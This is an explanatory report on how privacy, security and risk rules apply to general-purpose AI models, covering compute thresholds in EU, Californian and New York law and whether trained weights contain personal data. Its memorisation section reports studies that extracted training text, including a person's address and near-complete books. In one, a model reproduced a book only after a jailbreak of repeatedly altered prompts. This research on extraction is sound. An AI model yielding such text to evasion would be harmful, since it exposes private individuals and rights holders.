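# Privacy, security and risk rules for general-purpose AI models, and their effect on capability growth

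## General-purpose models and the three kinds of rule

General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks, such as writing text and code, producing images and operating a computer, and companies can build them into almost any kind of product. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Governments regulate these models through privacy law, security rules, and duties to manage the risk of severe harm. The European Union has the most extensive rules. China, South Korea and three US states have passed their own laws, while the US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

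### How developers make a model

A developer makes a model by starting with a neural network, a mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units, and adjusting the strength of the connections until the network performs well on a very large number of examples. The developer does not write out the model's behaviour line by line, as a programmer does with ordinary software. The connection strengths are called weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that weights scale the signals passing between units and so determine how an input turns step by step into an output. In practice, a finished model is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.

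Developers build a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes in detail. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model usually learns at this stage by predicting the next fragment of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little ability to respond as a user wants.

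Post-training then shapes the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a chosen dataset, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People may judge the outputs, or, in mathematics and programming, a program may check the answers automatically. Until recently, most gains in capability came from larger pre-training runs. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

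The resulting model still needs other components to become a product. In the same report's example, GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. Under Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph placed before the Act's articles, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

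Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), or publish the weights for download. Developers that offer only an API can cut off a customer or add a filter overnight. Once they publish the weights, they cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

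Thousands of products are built on a few models because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while adapting an existing one costs very little by comparison. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger models. A company that wants a tool for reviewing contracts therefore has a strong financial reason to build on somebody else's model.

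The developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model (or has it trained) and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, as a law firm might use the contract tool. The company between them, which built the tool, is a "downstream provider" in EU terms. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, read that term as excluding companies that merely put an interface on an unmodified model. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, OpenAI is the provider of both the model and the system when it offers ChatGPT.

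### Why product law had no place for it

The AI Act began as product-safety law, which judges a product by its intended use. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use into four tiers: prohibited uses, high-risk uses with heavy duties, limited-risk uses with some transparency duties, and the rest (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Software for screening job applicants would be high-risk, for example, but a spam filter would not. The general safety rules for lower-risk systems also depended on use. An authority could order the recall of a system whose risk exceeded what was acceptable for its intended purpose or its foreseeable conditions of use (*The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, 2023).

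A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same weights can rank job applicants and filter spam, so the model doesn't belong to any one risk tier. The economic think tank Bruegel argues in *The European Union AI Act* that product regulation works for single-purpose products because an assessor can work out the risks of that purpose.

The first proposal was to leave such models out. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, the body that represents the member states, circulated a text under which general-purpose AI "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Placing it on the market would therefore trigger no duties, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records. The reasoning was sound on the draft's own terms, but the result was perverse, because the more uses a product had, the fewer duties its maker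 would have. The duties would instead fall on downstream companies. A small firm selling a hiring tool would have to answer for a model whose training data it had never seen and whose weights it could not change if it used the model through an API.

Accounts differ on what changed legislators' minds. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, took EU legislators by surprise. Uuk (2026) replies in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that critics had pointed out the gap in August 2021 and that ChatGPT only made it impossible to ignore. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, one of those critics, and helped to shape the provisions, so he is not a neutral source, but the dates support his account. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted a position that put some duties on general-purpose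 systems on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared and too soon to be a response to it. ChatGPT could have influenced the stricter, tiered regime, which entered with the Parliament's position of June 2023, when ChatGPT was famous, and survived a 36-hour negotiation that December.

The Council's draft described a system "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", which kept the old test of intended purpose but broadened it. The final Act instead defines a general-purpose model by its capability, as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however it reaches the market. The rest of the Act still regulates systems by their use, so a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model falls under both sets of rules.

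The case for regulating the model is that its developer knows it best and can change it. Recital 101 of the EU AI Act gives model providers a particular responsibility because downstream companies need a good understanding of the models they build on. A fault in the weights also affects every product that uses them, and correcting it once in the model takes less work than correcting it in each product. But a developer cannot foresee what thousands of customers will do with its model, and many harms depend more on the setting than on the model. This is a good reason to keep the rules on use, but it does not justify exempting the developer, who is the only party able to test or alter the weights.

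US state legislators had no product-law framework to fix and wrote their frontier AI laws about models from the start. California's and New York's laws put duties only on developers.

### What each kind of rule protects

Privacy law protects people whose personal data is used. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a lawful basis for handling personal data and to collect no more than they need. It also gives individuals rights to see, correct and delete data about themselves, or to object to its use (*Safety Compliance*, 2025). The GDPR predates general-purpose models and does not mention them, but it applies to them because developers train on text that contains names, addresses and life stories.

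Security rules protect the model from theft and protect people from its misuse. They cover physical security, network controls and, above all, access to the model's weights. Of the nine frameworks CSIS compared, which ranged from US state bills to company pledges, only a proposal by the AI company Anthropic lacked such measures.

Risk rules protect the public from severe harm, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, or people losing control of a model. They typically require developers to have a safety framework, which is a written procedure for finding, assessing and reducing such risks. CSIS found that the regimes it studied all require developers to have a framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them.

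Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that a developer trained partly on patients' letters. How privacy law treats the case depends on whether the letters can be extracted from the model. The developer's compliance with security rules depends on whether it had guarded the weights properly. Risk rules cover whether the model could help the thief do something catastrophic, and whether the developer had tested for that before the theft.

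The three kinds of rule overlap in practice. Filtering the training data can remove both private details and dangerous knowledge, so it may serve privacy and public safety at once. The rules can also conflict. A developer that wants to catch misuse has reason to keep and read its users' conversations, but these are full of personal data, and privacy law requires it to hold as little of that data as possible.

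### How far a rule binds

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and breaking it usually carries a penalty. The AI Act and the GDPR are EU regulations, which bind companies directly without the need for national legislation, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. Both can also apply to companies outside the EU.

A regulator's guidance is weaker. The European Commission describes its guidelines on general-purpose models as not legally binding, but they set out how it interprets the Act, and the Commission also enforces the Act against model providers. A company may follow its own reading and risk a court disagreeing.

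The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and the European Commission says it "does not impose obligations". A company that signs can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission then focuses on whether it does. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance some other way. This puts some practical pressure on companies to sign, which is presumably why industry fought over the Code's wording. One complaint was that its provision on outside evaluators went further than the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

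Technical standards are detailed specifications from standards bodies. They are voluntary, but under EU product law a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A lack of standards can delay a law's application. The Council of the EU cited delays in preparing standards for high-risk systems when it considered amendments to the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reported that those amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead on time.

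Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty. Twenty leading companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks. A tracker that CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B-minus for keeping its promises and the other leading developers a C or worse. Such commitments can still become the basis for a statute. CSIS found that the state bills that matched what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

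### The main regimes

California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York then amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow California closely, but kept some differences, including a new office in its financial regulator that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois also requires developers to hire independent auditors, which Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a US state AI law. Because developers sell the same models nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

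The federal government has resisted this. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. The White House then considered a compulsory review of new models, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Congress has not passed any of the drafts that would displace state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a version that would do so for three years.

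| Regime | Main kind of rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Privacy | Applied since May 2018 |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (China) | Security and content, with privacy duties | In force since August 2023 |
| AI Act (EU) | Risk and security | Model duties since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Risk and security | In force since 1 January 2026 |
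| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Risk and transparency | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Risk and security | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Risk and security, with audits | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties a year later |
| US federal government | No statute on frontier models | Voluntary access to models before release, under an order of June 2026 |

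None of these regimes caps how capable a model may become, but each kind of rule could still affect capability growth because it affects something developers need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that pre-training is sensitive to any policy that limits access to data or computing power, and privacy law limits access to data. Security rules affect who can obtain the weights. Risk rules can delay a release, though the AI Act's model duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market, by which time the capability already exists. The rules' drafters mostly did not set out to answer whether privacy, security or safety rules can also change the speed and direction of capability growth, or who benefits from it.

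## Which models are covered: computing power, revenue and capability

The laws on powerful models impose similar requirements on developers, but CSIS found that they diverge on which models and companies they cover. Legislators have mostly set the threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. Some laws also test the developer's size, and the EU lets its regulator consider a model's capabilities.

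### The lines in force

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify even above that threshold, and a very versatile model below it may still qualify.

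Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It weighs the model's size, training data, test results and reach, and presumes a large market impact once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model.

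Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The most demanding duties, such as writing, publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to "large frontier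 developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two figures, and Illinois took the same approach. South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for safety duties, with further criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is. A Michigan bill introduced in 2025, HB 4668, would instead cover a company that spent at least $100 million in a year on computing power for foundation models, with at least $5 million going to a single model.

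| Regime | Compute line | Test of the developer's size | Can a regulator add a model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 (indicative) | None | Yes, if the model is general enough |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 (rebuttable) | None | Yes, by designation |
| California | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | No |
| New York | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | No |
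| South Korea | 10^26, with other criteria | None for the safety duties | No |
| Michigan (bill) | None | $100 million a year on computing power | No |

### A worked example

Outsiders can estimate the compute behind an ordinary language model from two numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

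Suppose a developer trains a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta in 2024. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well under half of California's, so the EU's systemic-risk rules cover it but California's rules do not. The developer would have had to train the same network on about 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

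Most customers are far below the one-third threshold. To become a provider by modifying the model in this example, a company would have to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly one five-millionth of the threshold.

The formula covers only pre-training, so a developer must add the operations used in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts at each problem. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those active parameters.

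### The argument for counting operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The version that legislators rely on has three premises:

1. The more compute a developer uses to train a model, the more capable the model is, and so the more harm it could do.
2. The developer knows the amount before it releases the model.
3. Only large companies can afford very large amounts, so a high threshold spares small firms.

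If all three hold, a compute threshold identifies the models that most need scrutiny early enough for it to happen, and exempts the rest. The argument works even if compute is only a rough measure of risk. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other metrics as the technology changes. But a threshold can still fail if it misses the models it was meant to cover.

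### Does compute track capability?

Within one company and over a short period, training a model with more computing power and the same methods usually makes it more capable. This is why developers spend so much on large training runs.

The relationship is much looser across companies and years. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives the example of Qwen2 72B, an open-weight Chinese model that used roughly as much training compute as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks. The post's headline result therefore reflects both extra compute and better methods, and according to the post, their effects cannot be separated using the data.

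The strongest evidence against the first premise came from a developer. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on X that day, writing that the models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A figure for pre-training alone would have been little help in judging whether the models cross California's threshold.

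IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. He argued that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI takes on more of the research. A law that relies on 10^26 alone may therefore miss strong models, and he said this was why regulation had not covered the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

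On the same LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and it is large enough for all of SB 53's duties. But those duties concern frontier models, and a Claude model below the threshold is not one. California law would therefore not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report on most of the models it released in 2026. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but the statute was meant to end the reliance on voluntary reporting.

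A company that asks for a stricter rule may be trying to burden its rivals. McCandlish responds that the change could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Nobody outside the companies can check this comparison. Still, the disclosure gave competitors useful information about Anthropic's methods, as McCandlish acknowledged, and this makes a purely tactical motive less likely.

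### How fast a fixed line erodes

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a model gets from a given amount of compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many models and tests on a single numerical scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. From how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score, they estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

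At that rate, the time for the required compute to fall tenfold is

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. By this estimate, a capability that took 10^26 operations then would take about 10^25, the threshold Anthropic now recommends, by the end of 2026. Three years after the signing, it would take less than 5 × 10^23.

The EU's threshold is older. Negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, and three years at the same rate would lower the equivalent figure to about 5 × 10^22. That is below the figure the Commission uses as a rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose.

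These figures depend on the sixfold estimate, which is uncertain. In an earlier estimate, from 2024, the required compute halved about every eight months, and at that pace a tenfold fall takes 27 months. The results also depend on which model is the starting point. Many researchers believe that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model looks very efficient by comparison. And because leading developers keep their best methods secret, a newcomer may need far more compute than they do. Still, the required compute is clearly falling, and even at the slower rate a fixed threshold would be badly out of date within one or two legislative cycles.

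A fixed compute threshold can also end up covering too many models, because developers keep building larger ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick warns that California's SB 53 could likewise come to cover many more developers than its drafters intended.

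This explains why experts want to move the two thresholds in opposite directions. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic wants to lower California's to 10^25. Both can be right, because the thresholds they propose serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as those models grow, while one meant to cover every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon has to fall as such models need less computing power to train. SB 53's findings mention both aims. The legislature wanted the law to keep up with the most advanced models and avoid burdening smaller companies with less advanced ones, but it also accepted that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

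### What training compute leaves out

Distillation is one way to get a capable model from a small training run. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", so the student learns much of what the teacher can do. By the formula above, a student with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 1.8 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below California's threshold, even if the teacher was well above both.

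Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts some of this work by including synthetic data generation in a model's total training compute. But producing the teacher model's answers takes much less compute than training the teacher did. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly. It would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. California's definition does not mention distillation.

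Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it runs. A reasoning model may write out thousands of intermediate steps before it answers, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of a million tokens takes ten thousand times as much compute as one of a hundred. None of this changes the model's training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once may need only 10^24 in one that does much more work when it runs. Consistent with this, the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that letting AI agents use more compute in tests changed both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier.

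Software that gives a modest model memory, tools and the ability to act repeatedly adds to the problem, because the combination may do things that the model alone cannot. Downstream companies often build this software, and they would not count as frontier developers under California's law.

So only a weaker version of the first premise is true. Very high training compute is good evidence that a model is capable. But a developer that treats a model below the threshold as outside the law is inferring from low training compute that the model is not capable, and low compute is poor evidence for that.

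### Is the figure known before release?

The second premise is better supported, because a developer chooses the size of the network and the amount of data before training starts. It can therefore estimate the total computing power before buying any computing time. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to make this estimate before a large pre-training run begins. Capability tests cannot give the same advance notice, because they can only be run once the model exists.

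In California and the EU, any training a developer does after releasing a model also counts toward the total computing power used to train it. A model could therefore start below a threshold and cross it months later through reinforcement learning.

The larger difficulty is that only the developer knows how much computing power a model took. Ansari's study of hardware finds that the regimes it examined all rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent way to check them. A cloud company's billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what a developer used in its own data centre or bought from other providers. Developers usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates can be well off. Nesov guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but had to rework the calculation after Anthropic's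 disclosure.

Part of Nesov's uncertainty was about which number format the chips used. Modern chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, which lets them do more operations in the same time. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between them, so two developers could run the same chips for the same period and report quite different totals.

### Does a threshold spare small firms?

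Most companies cannot currently afford 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If it rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, not including staff, data or failed experiments. At the same rate, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

The best objection to Anthropic's proposal is that lowering California's compute line would bring in companies that the legislature meant to leave out. However, SB 53's separate revenue test would still protect them. A start-up above 10^25 operations but below $500 million in revenue would have to publish basic information about its model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework. These are light duties for a company that has just spent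 $14 million on one training run.

Sparing small firms from the rules can conflict with covering dangerous models. A small company that distils a very capable model may present more risk than a large one with an inefficient model. A compute threshold protects small firms on the assumption that they cannot build anything dangerous, and that assumption weakens every year as efficiency rises.

### Other places to draw the line

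A threshold based on capability would address the risk directly. The EU already has one in principle, since "high-impact capabilities" are the legal test and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. But regulators would need reliable measurements. Ho and colleagues point out that most AI benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, and the AI Security Institute's results show that a score depends on how much compute the tester allows. A developer that wanted to stay under a capability threshold could test with little compute and report a low score. Some measures depend less on the choice of test, such as pre-training loss, which Kaplan discusses as a possible basis for limits on development.

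Revenue is easier to verify, since companies already have auditors. But it measures past sales, and a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, such a laboratory would be exempt from the framework duty until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group convened by the governor, questioned thresholds based on the developer alone because a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. It favoured combining training compute with other measures.

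A threshold based on research spending avoids some of these problems. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train models tends to spend the savings on more experiments, so its total spending stays high even as each model takes less compute to train. The threshold would also cover a start-up with no revenue but enormous computing costs. Michigan's bill uses this kind of threshold, and so do two bills that California legislators introduced in December 2026. The first, AB 1, would apply its strictest rules to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) notes that AB 1 would also lower California's compute threshold to 10^25 operations. The second, SB 27, would cover developers that spend more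 than $1 billion and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

Spending tests are weak in one respect: somebody has to decide what counts as frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* they worry that the bill counts only spending on models above 10^25 operations. A company could escape the law by moving its research to smaller models, without cutting its budget. The spending test would then have all the problems of a compute threshold. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

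Inflation and falling chip prices complicate dollar figures too. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. Under a separate test, it would have covered fine-tuned models only if they cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. As chips improve, $10 million buys more operations each year, so even a threshold that tracks inflation would exempt steadily larger runs.

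Legislators could also define the frontier relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold of a tenth of that run would capture a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the list of covered models from growing, but it wouldn't address dangerous models becoming cheap. A frontier model that regulators considered dangerous in 2026 would fall outside the rule once somebody completed a training run more than ten times as large.

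Each test misses different cases, so a combination can work better than any one of them. The most promising combination is a low compute threshold to identify models worth examining, a spending or revenue test to decide which developers bear the heavier duties, and a power to designate a model that falls below both. The EU has the first and third, and California has only the second. Designation is especially useful for distilled models, because a regulator may learn what such a model can do long before it learns how much compute went into it. Its drawback is that developers cannot work out in advance whether they will be covered.

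### Who can move the line

Thresholds set in law will need changing, and the regimes differ in how easily they allow it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the EU's thresholds without reopening the Act. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission is not required to update the thresholds on a schedule.

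California considered a similar power and dropped it. A California Assembly committee analysis of July 2025 describes a version of SB 53 that let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, and a later Assembly analysis records that amendments removed this power. Instead, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature, which must pass a new law to adopt them. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours a limited law, says SB 53's value will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

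This may work in a state whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that it would not work in Congress, where a change can take years even when there is general agreement. Under the sixfold estimate, a threshold of 10^25 set in December 2026 would have to fall to 10^24 by about March 2028 to keep covering the same capabilities.

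## Whether a trained model contains personal data

Privacy law has no compute threshold. The GDPR applies to any company that handles personal data, whatever its revenue or the size of its model. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if the organisation holding the information or somebody else could work out who it concerns by means they are reasonably likely to use. If nobody could, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

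The text used to train a large language model almost always includes personal data. People dispute whether the finished weights also contain it. The weights are numbers, and nobody can find a name by opening the file, but a user of a chatbot that runs on them can often find out where a particular professor works.

The GDPR's rights of access, correction and erasure apply to a model itself only if its weights contain personal data. Otherwise, they apply only to the training data and to what users type in and get back. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that, if the weights do contain personal data, companies that buy or license models might take on the same duties as the buyer of a large database of personal information.

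### How models memorise text

Pre-training mostly teaches a model general patterns, such as grammar. But when a passage appears many times in the training data, training also makes its exact wording a likely output. The model has then memorised the passage, and a user who enters the opening words may get the rest back.

To measure this, researchers take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and look at the next 50. They read off the probability that the model assigns to each correct token and multiply the results:

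p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

For p to reach one half, each correct token needs a probability of about 98.6% on average, which rarely happens with text the model has not seen. The value of p also indicates how much work extraction takes, because someone who prompts the model repeatedly will need about 1/p attempts on average.

Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2 in 2021, including one person's name, phone number and address, and Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023. Regulators relied on this early work when they first took positions. Later studies found far more memorised text. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested open-weight models on a large collection of books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). The models had not memorised most of the books, but for 42% of the first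 Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of producing the next 50 tokens word for word. The figure for Meta's first Llama model of similar size was 4.4%.

Safeguards on commercial models do not reliably stop them from reproducing training text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of these models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. They recovered, almost word for word, 76.8% of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% of the same novel from Grok 3, without having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced up to 95.8% of a book, but only after a jailbreak, in which they altered the prompt repeatedly until the model complied. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

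These results show that weights can store long texts, but famous novels are a poor guide to private individuals. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the web, while an ordinary person's address may appear on a single page. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can store in total in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so the models could only get them right by memorising them. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds for a much larger model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, the total is

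3.6 × (4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 1.5 × 10^12 bits,

or less than a tenth of a bit for each of its 15.6 trillion training tokens. The model cannot have kept most of its training text. But it takes only about 30 bits to pick out one address from a billion, so there is ample room for some people's details, and the average does not reveal whose.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that adding some people's personal details to the training data increased memorisation of other people's by up to about 7.5 times. Removing one person's details could also cause a model to memorise somebody else's. A developer therefore cannot judge how exposed a person is from that person's data alone.

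### Three legal answers

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, a German regional regulator, concludes that language models store no personal data. It argues that a model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that the weights capture only how such tokens tend to follow one another. No token relates to a particular person, the paper says, unlike the IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers that the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal data. It also argues that extracting training text takes so much expertise, time and money that nobody is reasonably likely to do it, and that doing so may be illegal under German law. On this view, a company can store a model without triggering the GDPR, and people can make data protection requests only about a chatbot's inputs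 and outputs.

The token argument is weak because an address book also relates to people through the arrangement of its letters, not through any single letter. The studies of books show that weights can preserve an arrangement for pages at a time. The Hamburg Commissioner also rightly notes that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set from a model, but that does not help a person whose details did survive. The argument from effort is better because it applies the legal test, but it depends on how good the attacks are. It also assumes that an attacker has to compare the output with the original training data to know whether it is genuine, although somebody looking for an address can check it in the phone book or by visiting.

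The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, took a different view after Ireland's regulator asked for its opinion. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to give it out. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

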